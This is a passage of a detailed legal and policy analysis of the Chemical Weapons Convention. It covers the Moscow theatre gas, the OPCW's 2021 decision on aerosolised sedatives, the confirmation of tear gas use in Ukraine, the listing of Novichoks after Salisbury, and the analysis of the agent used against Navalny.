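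In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case brought by survivors and relatives of the dead. It held that Russia's decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life, given the danger that the militants would kill everyone in the hall. But it found that the poorly planned rescue and inadequate investigation did violate that right. The Court applied human rights law, so its judgment does not settle whether the gas was a chemical weapon.

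### Three readings of the same clause

On the most permissive reading of the Convention, riot control is only one example of law enforcement, and police may use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1 if its type and quantity suit the task. Supporters cite executions by lethal injection, which are unrelated to riots but which the American statute expressly counts as law enforcement. If this reading is right, Russia could defend the Moscow operation as a hostage rescue that went badly.

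A stricter reading allows police to use riot control agents and nothing else. The best argument for it is that the treaty makes states declare their tear gas, so it would be odd to let them keep secret stocks of much stronger drugs for the same police. In 2013 Germany and Switzerland told other states that their own laws followed this limit. But if the drafters had wanted it in the treaty, they could have listed "domestic riot control" as the permitted purpose and left out "law enforcement".

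On the third reading, law enforcement covers more than riot control, but a chemical's type must still fit its purpose. Police who release a gas into a crowded hall cannot control how much each person breathes in. A child near a vent may get many times the dose of a man at the back, and a dose that quickly disables a gunman may stop someone else's breathing. If no quantity will reliably disable everyone without killing some of them, the chemical is the wrong type for a police operation.

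This last reading fits the text best, because it gives "law enforcement" its ordinary breadth without making the condition redundant. Awkwardly, it also makes a chemical's lawfulness depend partly on pharmacology, so a safer drug might one day be permitted.

Some lawyers also doubt that the siege was a law enforcement matter. The militants and the soldiers who stormed the theatre were on opposite sides of a war in Chechnya. But freeing hostages in a country's own capital is a normal task for its police. The OPCW never ruled on the case.

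### The decision of December 2021

Australia, Switzerland and the United States led the effort to have the Conference of the States Parties settle the question. Russia resisted, maintaining in a paper for the treaty's review conference in November 2018 that police use of such aerosols "is not regulated" by the Convention, according to a history of the decision published by the OPCW (2024).

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) covers chemicals that act mainly on the brain and spinal cord. The Executive Council recommended a draft on 11 March 2021, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December. The Conference decided that releasing these chemicals as an aerosol "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes as a 'purpose not prohibited'".

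The Conference based this on advice from the Scientific Advisory Board. The Board had found that such chemicals can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols because they spread unevenly, people react differently to them, and police need them to work fast. It had also concluded that they are not riot control agents, since their effects usually go beyond passing irritation. In the preamble, the Conference also recalled that types and quantities must fit the purpose. It thus came close to the third reading, though it did not declare that police may use only riot control agents.

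The decision applies only to aerosols, so it does not cover execution by injection. It also does not cover the use of these chemicals in medicine or for other permitted purposes. Because it is based on the current state of science, it includes a request that the Board keep the subject under review.

For governments, its most important effect may be on stockpiles. If police have no lawful use for a grenade that spreads an anaesthetic, the grenade is a chemical weapon, and the state must declare and destroy it. The US State Department wanted to stop governments from building military arsenals "under the guise" of policing, as Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* reported. (The headline is misleading, because the decision concerns drugs such as fentanyl, while nerve agents such as sarin were already out of bounds for police.)

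### The opponents' case

The vote was 85 to 10, and Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* notes that Russia voted against. Russia had set out its objections that March, when the draft had 32 sponsors. By December, the number of sponsors had risen to 52 (OPCW, 2021).

Russia mainly objected that the draft neither listed nor defined the chemicals it covered. It argued that almost anything that affects the body involves the nervous system somehow, so any government could accuse any other of a violation. It wanted a list, agreed definitions of terms such as "law enforcement purposes", and a formal amendment to the treaty, which states would have to ratify.

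The boundary is vague, and a drug with mixed effects could cause a dispute, but the Convention's own definition of a toxic chemical is open to the same complaint. A list of forbidden sedatives would miss any new drug, a problem that the negotiators of the 1980s avoided.

Russia also warned of harm to industry, because companies produce hundreds of thousands of compounds that act on the nervous system and are developing inhaled drugs. This objection is weak because the decision concerns only law enforcement, not medical products such as migraine inhalers.

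A better argument was that danger depends on how police use a chemical as well as on which one they choose. Russia cited an example from the Scientific Advisory Board in which pepper spray, a lawful riot control agent, set off a panic in a crowded nightclub and 19 people died. But this example does not show that a drug with a narrow safety margin is acceptable. Better crowd management might have saved the people in the nightclub, whereas planning could not give every hostage in a theatre the same dose.

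Russia's remaining argument was that security forces responding to terrorism sometimes need to disable people at once, and that only an inhaled chemical could do this quickly and reversibly. This is a serious argument if the militants in Moscow would otherwise have blown up the theatre, because a gas that kills one hostage in seven might still be better than a bomb that kills them all. But it supports accepting a lethal weapon in an emergency, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the effects are reversible.

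The same paper criticises American research on sedatives as "non-lethal" weapons, including a Pennsylvania State University study that assessed 32 drugs. It asserts that such work contradicts the Convention because incapacitating chemicals are toxic chemicals under Article II. They do meet that definition, but the argument is hard to reconcile with Russia's 2018 statement that the Convention did not regulate police use of them. Russia also wrote that the Schedules list such chemicals, but fentanyl is on none of them.

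### What an "understanding" binds states to

Russia maintained that an "understanding" is valid only if it follows from rules already in the treaty and the parties have reached consensus. Under the Conference's own rules, however, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide a matter of substance if attempts to reach consensus fail. The supporters had almost 90 per cent of the votes cast for or against, though 98 of the 193 states parties abstained or did not vote.

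The Conference therefore had the power to adopt the decision, but that does not make its interpretation binding on every party. Under the general law of treaties, an interpreter must take account of any later agreement between the parties about their treaty's meaning. Ten parties voted against this decision, so it is hard to call it an agreement between all of them. The International Court of Justice similarly held in 2014, in a case about Japanese whaling, that resolutions passed without Japan's support could not count as an agreement on how to interpret the whaling convention.

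A state that voted for the decision could hardly claim later that its police may spray an anaesthetic into a building, while one that voted against it can still argue about the meaning of Article II. If the majority's reading is correct, however, the opponents have been bound by it since they joined the Convention, because the obligation comes from the treaty itself. The decision also has some practical force inside the OPCW, since the treaty requires the Executive Council to act in line with the Conference's decisions. The Council would start from the majority's reading if it had to consider another case like the Moscow theatre. The Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) describes such use as forbidden, which is how most of the sponsors see it.

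### What a laboratory cannot tell

The table gives examples of how the same chemical can be lawful or unlawful.

| Chemical | Lawful use | Unlawful use |
|---|---|---|
| CS, a common tear gas | Police disperse a riot | Soldiers drive enemy troops out of a trench |
| Fentanyl | A hospital anaesthetises a patient | Police spray it into a building (on the 2021 reading) |
| Chloropicrin, on Schedule 3 | A farmer fumigates soil | Soldiers use it against enemy troops |

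A laboratory would get the same result for both uses in each row, so to judge whether anyone broke the treaty, investigators also need to know where the gas was released, by whom, and against whom. Traces of CS in a street, for example, may mean only that police used it to control a riot. Sarin is different, because no permitted purpose involves releasing it on people. Traces of it on the clothes of people poisoned in a street are therefore strong evidence that someone violated the treaty.

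In the Moscow case, everyone knew who had released the gas and where, and the argument was about the law. The argument over Ukraine is mostly about whether Russia has used riot control agents as a method of warfare. Russia denies doing so, and acknowledged in a 2021 paper that the Convention "explicitly prohibits" it.

### Tear gas at the front

Ukraine's foreign ministry has counted 14,189 cases since February 2023 in which Russian forces used munitions containing hazardous chemicals, and says 3,664 soldiers sought medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025) reported that three had died by February 2025.

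Drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts. The gas rarely kills, but it is meant to force soldiers into the open, where other drones or artillery can hit them. The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield* describes this method, which closely resembles what critics objected to in Vietnam.

The large totals give little information about which chemicals were involved. A Ukrainian officer told the newspaper that the army had identified the chemical in only 15 of the 323 cases Ukraine recorded in one month of autumn 2024. The army did not have enough of the expensive detectors it needed. In a July 2025 statement to the Executive Council, Ukraine (2025) acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of its cases involved munitions of unspecified types.

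Britain and the United States have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent. This allegation is more serious in one respect, because chloropicrin is on Schedule 3 and so cannot qualify as a riot control agent. But the OPCW's laboratory findings from Ukraine concern CS, and the evidence for chloropicrin consists mainly of government statements.

### The OPCW's visits

In May 2024 the OPCW found Russia's and Ukraine's accusations against each other "insufficiently substantiated", according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. Ukraine then asked the Secretariat to send experts on technical assistance visits.

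The first report covered an incident on 20 September 2024 near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine gave the experts a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories, working separately, found CS in the grenade and in soil from a dark splatter beside it. The experts also checked documents, digital files and witness testimony, and concluded that Ukraine had maintained the chain of custody, the record of who had handled the samples.

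Chemistry World's headline went further than the report. The OPCW had stressed that it did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical (The Moscow Times, 2024). Finding CS in a front-line trench, where it would have no riot-control purpose, makes it very likely that somebody used it as a method of warfare. But the experts had not collected the samples themselves, and they could not tell from the chemistry whose drone had dropped the grenade.

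In February 2025 the OPCW sent Ukraine a second report, covering three incidents in October 2024 near Illinka and Mariivka (OPCW, 2025). Ukrainska Pravda reported that laboratories found CS in four Russian-type grenades and in soil and grass. A third report followed in June. By then, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the Secretariat had told the Executive Council that its mandate on these visits "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Its job was to determine whether the grenades had been found along the front line.

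### Ukraine's national report

Ukraine tried to fill that gap with a 79-page report of its own, which the OPCW circulated to all states parties on 17 November 2026. The report returns to the Illinka incident and names Russian forces as responsible. BlackSeaNews' *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS* summarises its findings:

- At about 16:30 on 20 September 2024 a Mavic 3, a small commercial drone, dropped an RG-Vo grenade containing CS on a Ukrainian position.
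- The pilot was on the Russian-occupied left bank of the Dnipro, near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.
- A Russian factory had made the grenade in the second quarter of 2024 and sent it to a specialised military arsenal.

Investigators also found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping a tear gas grenade on Ukrainian troops (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*).

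These findings address questions the laboratories could not answer. The grenade's origin alone is weak evidence, because armies capture each other's munitions. The drone's flight from Russian-held territory would be much stronger evidence, but establishing it depends on the digital evidence.

The Secretariat helped under a provision that no state had used before. The Conference's June 2018 decision, which also led to the Syria team, allows the Secretariat to lend expertise to a state party investigating an attack on its own territory. According to Ukraine's ambassador, the Secretariat first trained the Ukrainian investigators in its procedures and later assessed how well they had followed them. It found that their sampling and their handling and preservation of digital evidence met OPCW standards, but it did not endorse their conclusions.

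Some governments blurred this distinction. In the November statement published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, Britain moved quickly from the Secretariat's approval of the method to its own view that the conclusions were "clear". Good procedures make the conclusions more credible because they reduce the chance that someone contaminated a sample or altered a file. But investigators can handle every item correctly and still draw the wrong inference. The Secretariat was also judging people it had trained, though its standards predate this investigation and other states can compare them with the published report.

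On 19 November, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian regimental commander as a suspect, according to the newsletter Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). The prosecutors allege that he ordered attacks in which his troops dropped at least seven chemical grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025, but no court has tried him.

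### Russia's denials and counter-claims

Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed the report on 26 November. He told the Conference that nobody could verify where its documents came from and that it relied on "a fabricated publication from a fake and no longer existing Telegram channel". According to TASS's *Russian experts could evaluate Kiev's report on chemical incidents if warranted*, he concluded that the material could be neither confirmed nor refuted. If so, he cannot know that the video is fabricated. The channel's deletion is still a fair objection to the report, because other states can no longer check the original post. But doubts about the video would not affect the evidence from the grenade, the soil samples and the witnesses.

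Russia has also objected to the OPCW's visits, arguing that the treaty's provision for technical assistance does not allow the Secretariat to interview witnesses or investigate, as TASS reported in 2025. In September 2026 Tarabrin questioned the experts' honesty and impartiality and pointed out that the Secretariat had still not named a culprit, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Secretariat has not named one because its mandate for these visits did not include doing so, and Russia opposes widening that mandate.

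Russia accuses Ukraine of the same conduct. In a letter to the United Nations, the Russian Federation (2024) alleged numerous cases of Ukraine using toxic chemicals and riot control agents against soldiers, officials and civilians. In November 2026 Tarabrin said that Russia regularly gives the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian use of chloropicrin, according to the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. Ukraine denies using any riot control agents in the war.

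Russia has not asked the Secretariat to test its evidence. According to TASS, Russia says this is to protect international experts from Ukrainian attacks. Experts would be in danger near the front, but they could receive samples well away from it. Ukraine (2026) accuses Russia of avoiding the Convention's verification mechanisms. Russia's claims could still be true in part, and they should be held to the same standard as Ukraine's. So far, independent laboratories have confirmed CS only in samples that Ukraine supplied.

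On 25 November the EU joined non-proliferation directors from 34 countries in a statement demanding an end to the use of riot control agents in Ukraine. They also asked for the "identification of perpetrators through the mechanisms of the OPCW", as The Kyiv Independent's *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* reported. The statement's supporters describe the OPCW's existing powers differently. A week earlier the EU had urged the OPCW to "exercise its mandate" to attribute responsibility, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU calls on Russia to stop using chemical weapons against Ukrainians*, which implies that it already has one. Ukraine asked states parties to establish an effective mechanism, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*, which suggests that the OPCW still lacks one. The OPCW team that named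 the Syrian air force as a perpetrator has a mandate only for Syria.

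## Salisbury and the first change to the lists

The nerve agent that killed a woman and left four other people seriously ill in southern England in 2018 was a Novichok, one of a group of agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet weapons programme, had described the group in a book in 2008, but the agent was still not on any of the three Schedules when the poisonings occurred. Governments had practical reasons for leaving chlorine and tear gas off the Schedules, but no such reason applied to this agent, which had no known peaceful use. After the poisonings, states parties changed the Schedules for the first time since the treaty took effect.

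### Salisbury and Amesbury

Sergei Skripal was a Russian double agent who sold secrets to Britain and moved there after a spy swap in 2010. On 4 March 2018 he and his daughter Yulia lost consciousness on a bench in Salisbury. Someone had put nerve agent on the handle of Skripal's front door, as the Polish broadcaster Polskie Radio recounts. Nick Bailey, a police officer who went to search the house, also fell seriously ill, but all three survived.

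On 30 June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed herself from a perfume bottle that her partner, Charlie Rowley, had found and given to her. She did not know that it contained nerve agent. Rowley became seriously ill but survived. Sturgess died on 8 July, according to the British radio station Coast FM.

Lord Hughes, a former Supreme Court judge, led a public inquiry into her death and published the *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report* in December 2025. He concluded that the agent in the bottle most likely came from the same batch as the agent used on the Skripals, and that it had been made in Russia (Chemistry World, *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*). He attributed the attack to three officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and found that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised it. The Irish Times' *Putin bears ‘moral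 responsibility’ for Novichok death of UK woman, inquiry finds* (2025) gives the names the officers used.

Russia has always denied involvement. It dismissed the inquiry's findings as "tasteless fairy tales", according to the news report *Putin 'morally responsible for Dawn Sturgess death'*. Hughes heard some of the intelligence evidence in closed sessions, so outsiders cannot assess everything he relied on.

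### What the samples proved

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Alexander Kelle's 2022 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives the fullest account of what followed at the OPCW. Kelle was a policy officer there until December 2019. On 13 March 2018 Britain told the Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, having either used the agent or lost control of it. Britain also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s.

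Russia's ambassador called the accusations "unfounded" and "absolutely unacceptable" and suggested that Britain use the treaty's clarification procedure. Britain instead raised the matter in the Council and asked the Secretariat for a technical assistance visit. Russia had a fair procedural point, since the treaty encourages states to try clarification first, though it does not require them to.

An OPCW team took its own samples from the victims and the surroundings. Several laboratories analysed them independently and confirmed that the chemical was the one Britain had reported, but they could not tell who had made it. In its statement of 18 April, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*, Britain acknowledged that neither its own laboratory nor the OPCW had identified the country of origin. It blamed Russia because, in its view, only Russia had the technical means, the operational experience and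 a motive.

Russian officials responded that Western states might have invented or produced Novichoks themselves, and cited scientific papers and patents that used the word. Kelle reviewed this literature and found that it did not support the suggestion. Most of the patents covered medical treatments for poisoning, and some covered protection and decontamination. They mentioned Novichoks only in long lists of chemicals that the invention might work against, and none claimed the invention or production of a nerve agent.

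The agent on the door handle and whatever remained in the bottle were chemical weapons under Article II, because attempted murder is not a permitted purpose. The attack was therefore unlawful whether or not the Schedules listed the agent. If Russia had a stock of the agent for such operations, it had also been obliged to declare and destroy that stock since joining the treaty.

### Why nobody had listed the Novichoks

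The drafters completed the Schedules in 1992, when the Soviet work was still largely secret. After the treaty took effect in 1997, any state party could have proposed an addition, but none did for more than twenty years.

The Scientific Advisory Board discussed Mirzayanov's book in April 2011. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), members stressed that nobody had confirmed or peer-reviewed his claims. They noted that some of the chemicals in the book already fell under a broad entry on Schedule 2. The Secretariat told them that no state had ever declared any of these. The rest were unscheduled. States do not have to name unscheduled chemicals in their declarations, so the Secretariat could not tell from its files whether any plant was making them.

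The following year the Board prepared advice for the treaty's review conference. It wrote in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" to assess the Novichoks, and pointed out that the general purpose criterion already covered every chemical that might become a weapon. The Board's chair, Stefan Mogl, told states parties in *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2013) that the Board had not specifically recommended amending the Schedules, although some observers had proposed doing so.

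The Board was right about the state of the evidence. Published accounts contradicted one another about what the agents were, and Kelle found no verifiable data on how toxic they were or how to detect them. But secret weapons are hard to confirm through peer review, because the scientists who know most about them are usually not allowed to publish, and outsiders have good reasons not to make them. In this case, samples taken after an attack provided the missing confirmation.

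The breadth of the ban probably made the delay easier to accept. Chemicals missing from the lists were still banned as weapons, so there was less pressure to keep the lists current.

Governments also worried that listing the agents would help others make them. The Schedules are public, and a new entry has to describe the chemical precisely enough for states to apply it. An entry would also show which of the conflicting published claims governments took seriously. Kelle writes that delegates raised this concern frequently in 2018 and 2019, and the Board asked states to share what they knew in ways that limited the risk.

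Secrecy also had drawbacks, because hospitals and laboratories cannot prepare for a poison that nobody will describe. In May 2018 the Director-General issued the OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* to help the Board advise him. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent some of the papers and patents it had been citing against Western governments. The Board found no commercial source or current use for any of the families of chemicals it reviewed, and it recommended that states consider adding the new agents to the Schedules.

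### What a listing adds

The press often described the change that followed as a ban. Arms Control Today's headlines referred to a "banned chemicals list". Chemistry World corrected a headline in December 2019 because it implied that the chemicals had been outlawed outright, although the article beneath it correctly explained that using a Novichok in Salisbury was already a breach of the Convention.

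Listing brought the agents under the strictest rules for reporting and inspection. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out what changed:

- A state may make the agents only in the few kinds of facility that the treaty allows for Schedule 1 chemicals, and must give the OPCW a detailed description of each declared one.
- It must report every year what each facility did and what it plans to do.
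- It must notify the OPCW of any transfer to another state party.
- Inspectors visit a newly declared facility as soon as possible.

Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at the University of Leeds, told Chemistry World that the OPCW monitors Schedule 1 chemicals "down to milligram quantities". Before the change, the agents that fell under Schedule 2 had a declaration threshold of one tonne a year.

The treaty does not specify what states must declare after a change to the Schedules, so the Secretariat had to work out part of the guidance itself. For example, a government might already have been testing gas masks against a Novichok in a laboratory it had never needed to declare. The Secretariat gave such governments until 2 October 2020 to declare the laboratory and did not require them to stop work in the meantime. It is unclear how many states this affected.

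Listing the agents also helped analysts identify them. OPCW inspectors identify chemicals by comparing them with a reference database, and Mogl had warned in 2013 that limiting the database to scheduled chemicals could prevent inspectors from recognising unscheduled ones. The Executive Council approved reference data on the newly listed agents in 2021 and 2022.

Listing the agent would not have protected the Skripals, because an intelligence service that plans to poison someone will not declare the poison. Listing does reduce how much an accuser has to prove. Before the agent was scheduled, a government caught with a kilogram of it could say that it was studying antidotes, and other states would have had to argue about its intentions. Now, making a kilogram in an undeclared facility is a breach even if the research is genuine.

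### Article XV's short route

States parties can amend the articles of the Convention only if none of them votes against the change at a special conference, and they must then ratify the amendment. Article XV provides a simpler procedure for technical changes, including any change to the Annex on Chemicals.

A state party sends a proposal to the Director-General, who passes it to all the others and later circulates an evaluation. The Executive Council then recommends that they adopt or reject it. The recommendation stands unless a state party objects within 90 days. If even one does, the next session of the Conference decides the matter as a question of substance, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change takes effect for every state party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, without ratification.

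One objecting government can therefore delay a change but cannot veto it. A state party must also formally propose a change before the process can begin. Guatemala asked about Article XV at a Council meeting on 4 April 2018, and two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General prepare a draft decision on changes to the Schedules. Kelle observes that those calling on the Secretariat to act did not fully appreciate the need for a formal proposal from a state party.

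### Two proposals, one gavel

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made the first proposal in October 2018, and Russia made its own six weeks later. Most of the dates below come from Kelle.

| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Executive Council | 14 January 2019: recommends adoption by consensus | 25 February 2019: rejects it by vote |
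| Objection | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference | 27 November 2019: adopts it by consensus | 27 November 2019: adopts a reduced version by consensus |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal covered two families of Novichoks, and the Director-General found no obstacle to listing them. Russia dissociated itself from the Council's decision in January but did not block it.

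Russia proposed a package of five elements. The Secretariat judged that four met the guidelines for Schedule 1 but the fifth, a group of 14 compounds, did not. According to Alicia Sanders-Zakre (2019), in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List*, a Canadian diplomat said Russia refused to remove the fifth element, so the whole package failed. The Russian embassy in the Netherlands blamed "politicized causes", while Canada's ambassador accused Russia of trying to distract attention from Salisbury.

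Both sides had political motives. The joint proposal came from governments that wanted Russia held to account, and it listed only agents associated with the Soviet programme. But the objection to the fifth element was based on treaty criteria that Russia had accepted, and the other states eventually approved the remaining four.

Burundi's objection in April prevented the Council's rejection of the Russian package from becoming final. Russia's objection the same month stopped the joint proposal from passing automatically and gave Russia until November to bargain. The sponsors refused to merge the two texts, but Russia dropped the fifth element, and the Conference then adopted both proposals "under a single gavel stroke", in Kelle's phrase. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), which contains the decision on the joint proposal, describes the poisonings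 in England only as an "incident" in Salisbury and a second exposure in Amesbury that caused "the loss of life". It does not mention Russia's alleged role or use the word Novichok.

Russia also gained something from the agreement. The fourth element of its proposal covered a different kind of nerve agent, which the United States had researched during the Cold War and which appears in patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s. The amended Schedule 1 therefore includes products of both countries' research. In *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Kimball links Russia's change of position to the acceptance of its proposal. The other states could probably have listed the Novichoks without Russia by a two-thirds vote, but consensus made it harder for Russia to dispute the new entries later.

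The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) and the Secretariat's guidance both give 7 June 2020 as the date the change took effect. The *Consolidated Text* records that the Director-General notified states parties on 10 December 2019, 180 days earlier. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, which seems to be a slip.

The joint proposal had taken 600 days to become law, and could have done so about eight months earlier without the objections. 600 days is quick for a treaty but would be slow for a threshold meant to keep up with AI computing power.

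### Families and single compounds

The two proposals also differed in how they described chemicals. The joint proposal defined two broad families, covering any chemical that matched the description, whether or not anyone had ever made it. Russia's versions of these families covered only seven compounds in total. The third element of Russia's proposal named a single compound.

Kelle calculated how many structures the broad approach takes in. Each family is a template with four places that can vary. Leaving aside rings, there are 879 possible groups to put in these places. Two of the places can also do without such a group, so they have 880 options each. The other two form an interchangeable pair. Since the order within the pair does not matter, there are 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. The total is

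880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹

or about 300 billion structures. That is the figure for one template, and the proposal had two. If ring variants and salts are included, Kelle finds no theoretical limit.

Russia objected that some members of such large families might not be very toxic. This is almost certainly true, since nobody can have tested more than a tiny fraction of them. Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with a high potential for use as weapons, and a description that covers billions of untested molecules is hard to reconcile with that purpose. Russia also argued that two families might not be enough, and academic researchers raised similar doubts about the coverage of both proposals.

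Listing a harmless compound can hurt companies that need it. In 2010 Denmark found that a pharmaceutical company was producing a Schedule 1 chemical as an intermediate in making a drug, and asked the Executive Council how the treaty's rules applied. Denmark withdrew the request after France presented another way to make the drug. The Board's 2011 report notes that changing a drug's production process can mean repeating toxicity studies and possibly clinical trials, which is slow and expensive. A company that discovered a useful medicine among the 300 billion structures would face similar problems.

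The sponsors could answer that no such company existed, since the Board had found no commercial use for these families. Any harm from listing too many chemicals was therefore hypothetical, while listing too few could leave another nerve agent undeclared. The Schedules had also listed families of chemicals since 1993. Schedule 1 names sarin only as an example of a family, and the negotiators had not tested every member of that family.

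Listing a broad family of chemicals also reveals less than listing single compounds, because readers cannot tell which of the family's billions of molecules prompted a government to list it. Delegates often worried about spreading knowledge, so this should have counted in favour of the joint proposal.

The broad approach seems better for Schedule 1. It would work much less well for Schedule 3, because those chemicals have large civilian markets and a loosely defined family could require thousands of ordinary plants to file declarations.

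The final text lists both families of chemicals and individual compounds. The Secretariat treated Russia's seven compounds as part of the joint proposal's two families, which became two new entries. Russia's single compound is the third, and the American agents are the fourth. Costanzi Research, the website of the chemist Stefano Costanzi, advises states to replace the single compound with the whole family it belongs to. He and Gregory Koblentz had recommended nearly the same compromise that the Conference adopted, along with further additions. Within three months of the new entries taking effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that none of them covered.

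### Is this molecule on the list?

Listing chemicals by family leaves fewer gaps than listing them by name, but family entries are much harder to use. A customs officer checking a shipment usually has a product name and perhaps a registry number, a code that identifies one particular chemical. The officer could look the product up in a list of names. To check it against a family entry, which is a technical description, the officer would have to know the molecule's structure and work out whether it fits.

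The registry numbers printed in the Schedules do not solve this, because in a family entry they identify only the examples. A matching number confirms that a chemical is listed, but a chemical without one may be listed too. The joint proposal's two families had no known registry numbers when the Conference adopted them. The number can mislead even for a single chemical. The Board found that the number printed for saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 poison, belongs to only one of the forms that the negotiators apparently meant to cover. It concluded in 2011 that the numbers had no "regulatory power" and were essentially aids to identification.

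A chemist can usually tell whether a substance is scheduled by comparing a drawing of the molecule with the description in the Schedule. Kelle points out that this is impractical for many of the officials who apply the treaty, because they are not chemists, and that they tend to prefer lists. Chemical names add to the difficulty, because one substance may have several correct names as well as a trade name, and substances with similar names may differ in legal status.

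Researchers have proposed software that would make the comparison automatically. In principle, the program could take a molecule's structure in a standard digital form, check whether it contains the fixed part of a family's template, and then check each variable part against the limits in the entry. It would report which entry applied, if any, so the official would not need to understand the chemistry. Costanzi Research already publishes the new entries in digital formats, with drawings of the structures, and in May 2020 the OPCW added an annotated list of structures to its guidance.

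Kelle cautions that someone still has to develop tools that non-chemists can use routinely. States parties would also have to agree on how to test them and whether to accept their results. These are partly legal questions. If a program cleared a chemical for export and a chemist later found that it belonged to a listed family, the exporter would want to know whether relying on the program was a defence. Two governments using different programs might also get different answers about the same molecule.

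A program of this kind would show only whether a chemical is scheduled. An official who took "not listed" to mean "permitted" would be repeating the old mistake about the Schedules, and the computer's result would make that mistake seem more credible.

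## The Navalny poisonings: two agents outside the lists

The new entries in Schedule 1 took effect on 7 June 2020. On 20 August, Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk to Moscow. Someone had poisoned him with a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not covered by any entry. He survived, returned to Russia and died in prison there in February 2024. Five European governments have since attributed his death to a frog toxin that has never been on a Schedule. Article II covers both poisons because killing a political opponent is not a permitted purpose, but it has been much harder to get an official answer about who used them.

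### How the OPCW identified the first agent

The flight made an emergency landing in Omsk, where Navalny was taken to hospital. Two days later he was flown to Berlin, where he stayed in the Charité hospital until 23 September, according to Jacques Maire, who reported on the case for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly.

Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance on 4 September. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020), its team arrived the next day. The team's only task was to collect samples, and Germany gave it no other information. On 6 September its members checked Navalny's identity against a photo document and watched hospital staff take his blood and urine. They kept the samples in OPCW custody until they reached the OPCW laboratory, which sent them to two designated laboratories after a further German request on 11 September.

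Both laboratories found signs of a cholinesterase inhibitor, a chemical that blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs, as nerve agents do. The traces it left in Navalny's body, called biomarkers, resembled chemicals in two of the new entries, one covering a broad family and the other a single compound. But the OPCW stated that the inhibitor itself "is not listed in the Annex on Chemicals".

The details are in a classified report, so outsiders cannot tell how close the agent came to being covered by the entries. Its resemblance to the single compound gives some support to Costanzi's advice to list that compound's whole family, though a wider entry might not have covered it either.

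Governments have sometimes claimed more than the OPCW did. *Addressing the threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2021), a joint statement by 45 states, said the Secretariat had confirmed exposure to an agent "from the Novichok group", but the Secretariat's published summary does not use that name. A statement by the United Kingdom (2021) more carefully described an inhibitor "structurally similar" to chemicals added to the Schedules in 2019. It also noted that five separate laboratories had found the inhibitor, a total that includes national laboratories as well as the OPCW's two.

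Even if the agent had been on Schedule 1, a laboratory could have made under 100 g a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without declaring it. Other states would still have had to show a forbidden purpose, which was easy once the agent was found in Navalny's blood. Its absence from the schedule did little to weaken the case that someone had used a chemical weapon. The OPCW team had no mandate to find out who had poisoned him, how, or where the agent came from.

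### Forty-five states ask for an explanation

In October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to consider sending experts. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, replied that a team could leave at short notice if Russia met the same legal requirements as Germany had, and if Navalny agreed to let the experts see his medical file and the samples Russia held (the OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*). The two sides exchanged letters until March 2021, but the visit never took place. Britain accused Russia of having "stalled and effectively blocked" it.

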